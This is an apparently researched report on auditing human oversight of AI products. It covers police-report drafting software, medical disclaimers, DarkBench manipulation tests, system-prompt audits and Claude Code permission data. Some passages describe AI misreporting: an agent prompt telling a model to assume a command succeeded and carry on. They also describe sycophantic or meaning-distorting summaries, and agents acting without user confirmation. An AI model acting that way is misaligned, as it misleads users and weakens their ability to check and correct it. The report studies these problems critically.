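| Pattern | Precision | Recall |
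|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Visual prominence | 84.0% | 100% |
| Creating barriers | 91.3% | 85.7% |
| Conflicting information | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Privacy mazes | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Hidden information | 85.0% | 40.5% |

An agent like this could probably find an oversized "accept" button or count the steps to a review screen. It would be poor at finding hidden settings, since it missed about six in ten cases of hidden information. The researchers suggest that it often failed to open collapsed sections or lost track of details from earlier pages. The eight patterns did not include preselection or repeated prompting, so the study does not show how well agents detect those.

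The accuracy figures are also somewhat generous. Sun and colleagues drew many of their worked examples from the same 100 brokers on which they tested the agent, though they removed identifying details. The figures also exclude every run the agent failed to finish. The browser software counted 95% of runs on the 100 brokers as successful, but a stricter check reduced this to 87%. Under the same check, 79% of runs on the remaining 356 brokers succeeded.

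Crashes and timeouts caused about a quarter of the failures, and security measures such as CAPTCHAs, which are meant to keep out automated visitors, caused another quarter. In about 10% of failures, the agent couldn't find any way to make a request. The researchers treated these as technical failures but acknowledged that a route that can't be found can itself be a dark pattern. The websites with the worst designs may therefore be missing from the results.

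Some cases would be difficult to judge even for an agent that saw everything. A broker that sent out personal data without checking identity would expose people to impostors, but a demand for a passport or a face scan may be excessive. The agent can easily detect the demand, but deciding whether it is proportionate means weighing the risk of fraud against the burden on the user, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

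Confirmation screens in AI products raise the same difficulty. A second confirmation makes sense before an agent deletes a customer database but is a nuisance before it renames a file. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents record facts separately from judgments and flag borderline cases as uncertain for people to decide. An agent costs about $0.52 per broker, which is cheap enough for a first pass over hundreds of products. The annotators' initial agreement was 52%, which suggests that the people who make the final decisions also need written rules and a second opinion.

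### Draft One's sign-off and optional safeguards

Axon sells Draft One to police agencies, so outsiders can't simply open it. They have to start an inspection from Axon's manuals and the records that agencies release. Axon's May 2026 guide requires officers to check drafts, telling them that careful review is "YOUR responsibility" and that they must not assume a draft is complete or accurate.

Officers encounter this requirement mainly when they sign. By default, they attest that they have done a detailed review and believe the report accurately represents their recollection of events, though the agency can change this wording. An officer could sign the default statement truthfully without having opened the recording, since it refers to memory.

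Officers can also take text out of Draft One before signing. Agencies that keep their reports in another company's system have officers copy the draft across. Without signing, officers can copy 250 characters at a time, up to half the draft, so they could take half of a 2,500-character draft in five pieces. This is tedious, so it may be rare, but it lets unreviewed text into a police report even though Axon tells officers to review the draft before copying it.

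Rejecting a draft takes more effort than accepting one. Officers select "Insert" if they like the preview. If they select "Discard", the software offers to let them add details for a better draft, then shows a survey, which Axon asks them to complete if they have time. The reason Axon gives for discarding a draft is that revising it would take longer than writing the report from scratch. The guide does not mention serious inaccuracy as a reason at that point.

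Most of the other safeguards depend on the agency:

| Safeguard | Default | How an officer could pass it without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | On, with wording the agency can change | Type a name |
| Bracketed placeholders for missing facts | On | Delete the placeholder |
| Block on felonies and arrests | On, but the agency can lift it | Enter a different incident type, which leaves a trace in the log |
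| Planted absurd sentences | Off | Delete the sentences that are obviously absurd |
| Minimum share of words changed | Off | Delete or move some words |

The last safeguard shows that requiring edits is different from requiring a check. An agency can demand changes to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, and can either block a report that falls short or only show a warning. At the lowest setting, an officer with a 400-word draft has to change 40 words. Deleted and moved words count, so the officer can meet the requirement by cutting a few sentences, whether or not they were accurate. An officer who compares an accurate draft with the video and finds nothing to correct would fail. The software does, however, exclude the removal of planted errors from the count.

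Only an administrator with permission to edit the agency's settings can turn these safeguards off. Draft One logs each change, so an internal auditor can find out who turned off a safeguard and when. Commercial pressure probably works against the stricter options. The ACLU quoted Axon's chief executive as saying that the planted errors were getting "not-great feedback" from agencies. Axon leaves that safeguard off by default, and many customers apparently prefer it that way.

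### Whether anyone can see what an officer changed

When EFF published its investigation in July 2025, Draft One discarded the original draft. An Axon director defended this by comparing the product to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word-processor draft has one author, whereas Axon's software writes the first version of a Draft One report and the officer edits it. EFF has the better argument on auditing, because without the first version nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the software or the officer.

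Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated two weeks before EFF's report, describes an "edit analysis" in which Axon itself compares drafts with the submitted reports to learn how accurate the drafts were. A language model removes personal information first. This is compatible with Axon's account of what it stores, because software can compare two texts before it deletes one of them. But it means Axon had a way to study officers' edits that its customers lacked.

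Axon's May 2026 guide describes the newer option to keep original drafts. Draft One saves the untouched first version, without the planted errors, but none of the officer's intermediate edits. An auditor could compare that version with the final report to see what changed overall. The guide still lists the option as planned for December 2025, which is a reason to check the live settings as well as the manual.

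Even finding the reports was difficult in 2025. EFF concluded from the documentation that agencies could not export a list of all officers who had used Draft One. But a 2025 edition of the Axon guide describes how to export every user's log and filter it for Draft One, though only for one of Axon's systems, so EFF's conclusion may have depended on the edition it read. The 2026 guide adds a ready-made report that covers all of Axon's systems. Axon's marketing copy describes this report as a tool "to drive adoption" that helps administrators "identify champions". It counts the drafts officers generate and the reports they submit or copy, so it measures how much they use the product but reveals little about how carefully they review.

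In practice, a disclosure line in the report helped departments find AI-drafted reports more than the logs did. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required officers to disclose their use of Draft One at the bottom of each report. Its staff searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such rule and told EFF that they couldn't make a list. A sergeant in Frederick noted that the department could find its AI-drafted reports until it turned off the automatic disclosure.

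In a reply to later criticism, Axon said that Draft One has safeguards "to make its use visible at every stage". This is partly true. Draft One logs each time an officer generates a draft and signs it, but the log doesn't show whether the officer watched the video or corrected anything. Agencies can choose whether to include the disclosure at the end of the report, and officers can delete it before they submit.

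### What Utah and California now require

Utah had already passed the bill when EFF published its findings, although EFF described it as still under consideration. Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025) reports that the bill passed unanimously and that its sponsor, a former prosecutor, knew of several agencies in the state that used Draft One. Under the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, a report written partly or wholly with generative AI must include a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. Agencies don't have to keep the draft, so the law provides no way to verify that review. A 2026 bill from the Utah Legislature proposed that agencies publish their AI policies online.

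California went further with a bill that became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, agencies must require each AI-assisted report to name the program and include a prescribed sentence about the use of AI. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". This statement is stricter than Axon's default wording about the officer's recollection.

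California agencies must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Under the law, a draft does not count as an officer's statement. This addresses one reasonable worry about keeping drafts, that a lawyer could present the software's mistake as the officer's testimony.

An auditor can compare each of these duties with Draft One's settings. The log already records the user and the footage. The default footer lacks California's prescribed sentence, so an agency has to write its own, and it also has to switch on draft retention. Another setting deletes drafts when the agency deletes the underlying video, which could happen before the report's retention period ends. Axon warns agencies about this and advises them to leave the setting off if they keep reports longer than evidence. A California agency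 that accepted every default would break the law, though the product allows compliance.

EFF had predicted that Draft One could not comply with the California bill because the software kept no drafts. In its guide, Axon presents the new retention option as support for "new legislation", so it seems to have changed the product because of the law, after criticism alone had not led it to do so.

### Microsoft's overreliance guidance as a checklist

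Dark-pattern classes help an auditor find designs that discourage checking, but they are less useful for noticing that a helpful feature is missing. Microsoft's framework on overreliance can fill part of this gap. It covers AI that works from a reliable source of data, such as search results or a company's documents. A police report drafted from a transcript fits reasonably well, as long as the transcript is good.

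Under the Microsoft framework, users should have a realistic idea of what the system can do, the product should signal when they need to verify something, and verifying should be easy. Each of these three goals comes with questions that an inspector can turn into entries on a form. The table applies some of these questions to Draft One as its 2026 guide describes it.

| Question adapted from Microsoft | What Axon's guide shows |
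|---|---|
| Does the product explain its limits, including the types and frequency of mistakes? | Partly. It labels recordings with poor audio "not recommended", and the guide warns of misheard words but gives no error rate |
| Do users learn how the system works? | Yes, in the manual. Drafts come from the audio, so they leave out anything nobody said aloud |
| Does the product signal where to verify? | Partly. Placeholders mark missing facts, but the guide describes no marking of doubtful words |
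| Does it encourage review before use? | Yes, through the signature. The stronger prompts are optional |
| Are the means of verification easy to find? | Mostly. The evidence is beside the draft or one click away, but new user roles cannot play the video by default |

Draft One does better on this list than EFF's criticism might suggest. Unlike many chatbots, it gives officers a direct route to the evidence. It does worst on the third question, because a placeholder can mark a missing fact but not a wrong one. Microsoft suggests highlighting words the model is uncertain about, and an auditor could look for such highlighting in any product that drafts text.

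Microsoft intended most of these questions for tests with users. It asks whether messages are *effective* and recommends usability testing to find out. An inspector filling in a form can establish only that a message exists. Microsoft also cautions that explanations, like sources, can increase users' trust even when the explanations are wrong. An inspector should therefore record whether a feature is present and leave the column for its effect blank until there are experimental results. The same applies to dark patterns. Experiments show that they can change people's choices, but the size of the effect depends on the design.

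### What a single inspection can miss

Companies often run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a screen to randomly chosen users and compare the results. An auditor with one account sees only one version. If a company shows a more prominent "accept" button to 10% of new accounts, an auditor who opens ten accounts has a 35% chance of never seeing it (0.9 to the power of 10), and would need 29 accounts to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the company assigns versions to each account independently, which it may not do if the accounts share a device or payment card.

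Interfaces can also vary by country, subscription, browser and past behaviour. Sun and colleagues placed their annotator in California for this reason, and acknowledge that one person's route through a site may miss some variations. Repeated prompting is especially easy to miss, since a suggestion to turn off approvals might first appear after the user has approved a hundred actions. An inspector has to use the product for days or weeks to find such a prompt. Every screenshot should be recorded with its date, version, region and plan.

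Settings that only administrators can see are harder to inspect, because opening more accounts doesn't reveal them. EFF sent public-records requests to dozens of police agencies, asking among other things for a screenshot of their Draft One settings. The police in Campbell, California, supplied one that showed the default acknowledgement and the default footer switched on. Other agencies claimed their settings were exempt from disclosure. EFF also found that fees and exemptions often make the police reports themselves unobtainable. California exempts police reports from disclosure, so outsiders there may learn which safeguards a department uses without seeing a report written under them. Private companies don't have to answer such requests, so an auditor of an AI tool used by a bank or hospital needs that institution's cooperation.

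An inspector who examines only the screen can't see everything that affects the quality of oversight, such as whether reviewers stay motivated. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with colleagues was also popular. But the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference, because they rarely saw an effect on the assistant or the students. The study suggests that reviewers may lose motivation even when the interface is well designed, though with eight participants it can't establish how common this is.

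## Scripted tests: what chatbots say about checking their answers

A chatbot writes new text for every question, so an auditor has to collect many answers to find out whether they encourage checking. In a scripted test, the auditor sends a fixed set of questions to successive versions of a product, records whether each answer contains a warning or advice to verify, and compares the rate with the developer's policy. Health suits these tests because a wrong answer can injure someone and developers tell users in writing not to rely on the product alone.

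### The fall in medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted disclaimers in answers from models by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The researchers compiled 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, with 100 on each of five topics: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, each with a question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They sent every item to each model three times between February and April 2025.

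The researchers used software and manual review to look for phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to see a doctor did not count, because it doesn't tell the user anything about the model's own limits. For the text questions, they found these average rates:

| Release year | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo only | 26.3% |
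| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, Grok 2, and several Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

The years refer to when developers released the models. All the answers date from 2025, so the study compares older and newer models, not what people saw in 2022. The averages also make the trend look smoother than it is. Only one model represents 2022. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash alone appears to account for more than half of the 2024 average.

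Comparisons between models from the same developer are more convincing. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and 0% for GPT-4.5. Google's fell from 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Disclaimer rates also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of answers about mental health but 0.3% of answers about medication safety. Across all models, medication questions had the lowest rate, at 2.5%, even though a wrong answer about a drug interaction can be dangerous and a pharmacist could easily check it.

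Sharma and colleagues report that the share of responses to images that included disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and the simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. But the decline in OpenAI's models is clear. For mammograms, GPT-4o's rate fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

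### Why another study found referrals in 97% of answers

The closest thing to a repetition gives a very different impression. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 real patient queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a medical professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse.

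Much of the difference comes from how the studies coded answers. Reis and colleagues used a five-point scale, from no disclaimer, through a general disclaimer, to three increasingly strong kinds of referral. They gave each answer the highest level it reached. Sharma and colleagues had excluded referrals. As a result, Grok 3 scored 0% in the Sharma study, while 89% of its answers in the Reis study contained an explicit or urgent referral.

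The questions differed too. Reis and colleagues kept only queries from people who described undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone about them, which ruled out 773 of the 1,000 they sampled. Telling these people to see a doctor is a more obvious reply than it would be for someone asking whether two medicines interact.

Neither study separately counted instructions to verify the answer itself, the message most relevant to this report. "I am not a doctor" describes a limit of the model, "see a doctor" recommends an examination, and "check this dose against the leaflet" tells the user what to verify and how. An auditor should code these three messages separately, because an answer can contain any one of them without the others.

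Both studies predate the models people use in late 2026, but some newer tests measure related things. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, published in August 2026, compared chatbots' advice with a consensus of experts. Coders reviewed 40 answers from each product and found a safety concern that involved too weak a referral in 2 from ChatGPT, 5 from Claude, 16 from Copilot and 15 from Gemini. The experts had decided when a referral was needed, which gives this design an advantage over a simple count. But it covers one dental specialty, and the results can't extend the earlier trend because the coders measured something else.

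### OpenAI's health rules

The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and say their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by The Post Millennial, also prohibit the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". When OpenAI revised those terms, some readers thought ChatGPT would stop discussing health. OpenAI replied that it had not changed how the model behaves, and its head of health AI said that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*.

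OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and released it to adults in the United States in July. Users can connect medical records and Apple Health data to have what OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) calls "more informed, personalized conversations". CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026) reports that the July announcement warned that ChatGPT can still be wrong about medical questions. Users can approve each request for their health data or grant lasting access. This approval protects privacy, so an auditor should not count it as a check on the medical answer.

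These texts are compatible, because a product can help people understand a blood test without diagnosing them. But an answer based on someone's own records looks more like a doctor's reading of the case than a general article does, so users may see less reason to check it. None of the rules quoted here includes a promise to put a warning in each answer. A rate of zero for GPT-4.5 therefore shows that its answers didn't repeat OpenAI's written caution, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise.

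### Where Google puts its health warning

Google has made a more testable statement about AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that appear above its search results. In a document about the feature, Google promises that for many searches on subjects such as health, where the quality of information is critical, the summaries will tell people "when it's important" to consult an expert or check what they have read. This is a claim about how the product behaves, so a scripted test could contradict it, although "many" and "when it's important" leave Google a lot of room for interpretation.

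*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a February 2026 Guardian article by Gregory, reported that the warning did not appear with the initial medical summary. According to the full report, which the Irish Examiner reprinted, users had to click "Show more" and reach the end of the longer text to find it. A note there, in smaller and lighter type, said that the content was for information only, that users should consult a professional for advice or a diagnosis, and that AI responses may include mistakes.

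Google did not deny any of this, but a spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that the Overviews don't encourage people to seek medical advice. The spokesperson said that, besides a "clear disclaimer", the summaries themselves frequently mention seeking medical attention when appropriate.

Google's reply relies on the distinction between referrals and disclaimers. Google could be right that many summaries say "see a doctor", and Gregory would still be right that the warning about mistakes was out of sight. Google gave no figure for "frequently", but an auditor could measure it by running a few hundred health searches and recording which ones produced a referral before any click. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used a web crawler to examine when the summaries appear and how faithful they are to their sources, and a similar crawler could record warnings.

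The placement matters more because Google shows the Overviews by default and users cannot permanently disable them, as a post on a BMJ blog pointed out. Google also promotes them on its help page as a way to "take the work out of searching", just above a notice that AI responses may include mistakes. Sharma told the Guardian that an immediate, complete-looking summary reassures people and discourages them from clicking "Show more". That is plausible, but neither she nor Gregory measured how many people clicked.

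Google has since removed Overviews from some medical searches and may have moved the warning as well. An auditor should also save both the short and the expanded view, because when the Guardian earlier criticised particular health summaries, Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal.

### DarkBench and manipulative replies

A reply can discourage checking in ways that a search for missing warnings won't detect, for example by flattering the user or distorting a source. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots for manipulative replies. They wrote prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour and used language models to generate more in the same style. They sent each of the resulting 660 prompts once to each of 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google.

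Three of the 14 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also graded all 9,240 replies, including their own. Human experts reviewed samples of the grading. Using three graders helps to expose favouritism, and the researchers found a possible case in which the Gemini grader rated Gemini models lower for promoting their own brand than the other two graders did.

| Category | What the graders looked for | Average rate | Relevance to checking |
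|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A summary or rewording that changes the original meaning | 79% | Direct: a user who reads only the summary can't notice the change |
| Sycophancy | Even slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13% | Direct: agreement removes a reason to check |
| Anthropomorphization | A reply that presents the chatbot as a person | 35% | Indirect: human-like features can increase trust |
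| User retention | Attempts to create a sense of friendship | 77% | Indirect, for the same reason |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | Slight, unless the user asks which AI to trust |
| Harmful generation | Willingness to produce harmful content | 55% | None |

The overall average was 48%, but it is of little use in an oversight audit because only two of the six categories bear directly on checking. The overall rate can even rank two models in the opposite order from the sneaking rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate of any model, 30%, compared with 55% for GPT-4o, but its sneaking rate was 84%, while GPT-4o had the lowest, 52%. An auditor concerned with people who act on summaries would do better to use the sneaking rate than the overall rate.

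The prompts were adversarial, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users encounter these replies. Kran and colleagues also didn't assess whether replies recommended verification. To test this, an auditor could add prompts in which the user says they are about to act, such as by taking a double dose tonight, and have graders record whether the reply suggests checking first.

### Auditing system prompts

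All three research teams tested models without the consumer products around them. Sharma's and Reis's teams both used APIs, which let software developers build on a model. Reis's team gave the models only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Commercial chatbots have a much longer *system prompt*, a set of hidden instructions that shapes their tone and behaviour in every conversation. A developer could add or remove a medical warning there without changing the model.

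Lin, Zhu and colleagues proposed in *AISPA* (July 2026) that independent auditors review these prompts in confidence before release. They tried the method on prompts from 88 products, taken from six public collections of leaked or published prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out passages relevant to eight subjects, such as truthfulness, the safety of actions and respect for the user's control, and marked each as protective or problematic. Six trained people checked its suggestions, and three experts made the final decisions.

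The researchers found at least one protective instruction in 98.9% of the products and at least one problematic instruction in 38.6%. The most common problem, affecting 18.2% of products, was instructions that undermined the user's control. In coding assistants and autonomous agents, these often told the model to carry out planned actions without first asking the user to confirm. One prompt told the model to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed" if it saw no output. A user who relied on that agent's report could believe the command had worked when nobody had checked.

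This is useful evidence for an oversight audit, because an instruction not to ask for confirmation can directly contradict a manual that tells users to approve actions. The total counts are less useful. The final data contain 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones, partly because the experts had to agree unanimously before calling anything problematic. Lin and colleagues also excluded instructions essential to a product's basic function. If a developer designs an agent to work without approval, the most important instruction could fall outside the audit.

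The prompts may also be out of date or incomplete. For 50 of the 88 products, the researchers found another version of the prompt in a different collection, but only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70%. They attribute many of the differences to updates and to what each collector recorded. Even an authentic prompt shows only what the developer told the model to do, so an auditor still needs a scripted test to see whether the model does it.

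### What a missing warning can mean

Sharma and colleagues see the decline in disclaimers as a safety concern. MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggested to O'Donnell in an interview that companies may drop them to win users' trust (*AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*). The data don't establish a motive, and there are more innocent explanations.

One defence of including fewer disclaimers is that the models improved. In the image tests, more accurate models did include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, another study from August 2026, doctors found no factual errors in 24 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking but found errors in 9 of 24 from DeepSeek-V3.2, so improvement is not a good defence for every developer. Twenty-four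 answers are also too few to show that errors are rare, because a model that was wrong 12% of the time would still produce 24 correct answers in a row about once in 20 attempts.

Better accuracy can justify fewer warnings. But if a developer's terms still tell users to verify everything, giving fewer warnings widens the oversight gap, even though users may be safer.

The warning may also have moved from the answer to the interface. If a developer replaces a sentence in each answer with a permanent line below the chat box, a test through the API will show warnings falling to zero, even though users still see one on every screen. A test can also overcount warnings. Google's appears in the expanded text, so a test that captured all of that text would count a warning that many users never reached.

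Restoring the disclaimer to every answer, as Sharma and colleagues recommend, might not help much. People may stop noticing a sentence they see every time, and experiments on whether disclaimers change behaviour have had mixed results. Users also can't tell from a constant warning which answers need checking, so Sharma and colleagues want the wording to vary with the seriousness of the case. The models that Reis and colleagues tested already varied their referrals this way. Only 15 of the 213 answers that urged immediate care were replies to low-urgency questions.

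An auditor needs to measure accuracy and warnings together. Suppose product A is wrong in 10% of its answers and shows a warning on half of them at random. In 1,000 answers, users will get 50 errors without a warning. Product B never warns but is wrong in only 2% of its answers, so users will get 20. If A instead put its warnings on the half of its answers that contained 90% of its errors, only 10 errors would lack a warning. A warns on 50% of its answers in both cases, so an auditor who measured only how often it warns would miss the improvement.

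### What a fair test must record

The text of the answer is only part of what an auditor needs to save:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date, model version, country, account type, and whether the test used the app or the API | Developers change products without notice, and the API leaves out the app's instructions and footers |
| The whole screen, before and after any click | A warning may be permanent, hidden or very faint |
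| The kind of message: limit, referral or instruction to verify | Different definitions produced 0% and 89% for the same model |
| Whether the answer was correct, and how serious any error was | A warning matters most on a wrong answer |
| Whether the message names what to check and links to a source | "Check this dose" is easier to follow than "AI can make mistakes" |
| Repeated runs and later turns in the conversation | A single reply may not be typical |
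| Agreement between independent coders | Even doctors disagree about what counts as a referral |

Repeated runs are practical. *Large language models for tympanostomy patient education* tested three AI products with the same questions about ear tubes repeatedly over 72 days in 2025. Two products' adherence to medical guidelines did not change significantly, while ChatGPT 4o's fell by about 6 percentage points. An auditor who tested on only one day in August and one in October could not have distinguished a gradual decline from ordinary variation.

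Longer conversations are harder to script but may matter more. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (July 2026) covered a case brought by Scott Winters. According to CBS News' summary of his complaint, ChatGPT-4o played down his dizziness and swings in blood pressure, and he delayed treatment for about six weeks before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him. OpenAI denies the allegations and says ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care.

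Reis and colleagues found explicit or urgent referrals in 88% of GPT-4o's answers to single questions. That result and Winters's account could both be accurate, because a model that refers a user to a doctor in its first reply may behave differently after weeks of conversation with them. Outsiders can rarely find out how often this happens. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform. Scripted tests can show which warnings a product gives, but only the developer has records of what users asked next.

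## Usage records: how people supervise coding agents

Developers of coding agents can see how people supervise the agents, because the software can log each permission request and the user's answer. Anthropic has published some of this data for its coding agent, Claude Code, and used it to justify a new default. An auditor can therefore compare the written requirement, the default and users' behaviour over the same few months.

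### How Claude Code's default and documents changed

In early 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In March, Anthropic called this "a safe default" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), but noted that it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. The post introduced auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate AI model) judges actions in the user's place. At first, users had to turn it on.

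On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and API users still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. Users who had already chosen another default might get a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computing costs, which removed one reason to avoid auto mode.

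Ten days after the switch, Anthropic's security page still told users, under the heading "User responsibility", that they were "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic said that in auto mode the classifier "reviews actions instead of you". The two statements are compatible if read literally, because the duty applies "before approval" and auto mode asks for few approvals. But a new subscriber would more likely read the first statement as a general duty, and would have few occasions to carry it out under the default setting.

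A copy of the page stored on 24 November differs. Anthropic now describes auto mode first and calls it the "built-in starting permission mode" for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor. The sentence on user responsibility does not appear. Two pieces of review advice remain, both in a list for people who work with untrusted content:

- "Review suggested commands before approval"
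- "Verify proposed changes to critical files"

The November copy also lacks the August page's advice that people working with sensitive code review all suggested changes before approval. But the copy contains only plain text and is missing the August page's headings and its whole section on privacy safeguards, so the responsibility sentence may have been lost when the page was copied. It is also plausible that Anthropic deleted the sentence deliberately, since it reworded many other passages between August and November. An auditor would need the live page or a complete copy to confirm that.

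If Anthropic did delete the sentence, it narrowed the oversight gap by changing the text and not the default, which was the same for subscribers in both months. An auditor who read only the November page would find the product fairly consistent with it and would not learn that the written requirement had been stricter.

In the August announcement, Anthropic keeps one clear requirement, still recommending that users themselves review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. This is narrower than the old sentence and easier to test. To follow it, a user has to recognise that such a change is coming and switch to manual mode, or write a rule in advance that makes Claude Code ask first. An auditor could check whether anything on the screen reminds users to do so.

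In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the same plans. The behavioural data it had published covered only Claude Code. Many users of the other apps are not programmers and may supervise an agent differently.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic, which infers that many are approving by reflex. *Approval fatigue* is a likely cause, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. One rejects all 10, plus 20 harmless commands that they would rather run differently. The other rejects 30 harmless commands and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but their catch rates are 100% and zero.

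A good agent would also have a high approval rate. If only 1% of requests were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected exactly those would approve 99% of all requests, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

The 97% also leaves out everything that users had already arranged not to see:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking.
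- 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

These choices can raise or lower the approval rate. Rules for routine commands remove the easiest approvals from the data, which should lower the rate. The least patient users also drop out of the data when they bypass requests altogether, which should lower it too if they would have approved nearly everything. But a rule may also remove a command that the user would sometimes have rejected, which would raise the rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. The increase from 93% to 97% can't be treated as a measured loss of attention, because both the users and the requests have changed.

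The bypass figure is better evidence about oversight because we don't have to guess what people read. In a quarter of sessions, nobody was approving individual actions at the start. Some of those users may have had good reason, such as running the agent on a disposable virtual machine where a destructive command could do little damage. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions had that protection.

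Users treat plans differently. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't simply approve whatever appears. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command, and it arrives before the work starts, when mistakes are easier to correct. But users who reject a plan may just want a better one. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore shows that people use the option to reject more often when they see a plan, but not how many dangerous plans or commands they let through.

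### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how supervision varied with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Manual approval was the default, so users had to change a setting or mode to turn on full automatic approval.

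More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concluded that people change how they supervise as they learn. Beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

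This interpretation is reasonable, and a fall in approvals doesn't necessarily mean a fall in oversight. But the evidence for active monitoring is fairly weak. The experience data covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised differently from the beginning. Even among experienced users, most turns had no interruption, and the logs don't record whether anybody was watching.

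An auditor who counted every interruption as a safety check would overstate how often users check for safety. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had received enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically about stopping a dangerous action.

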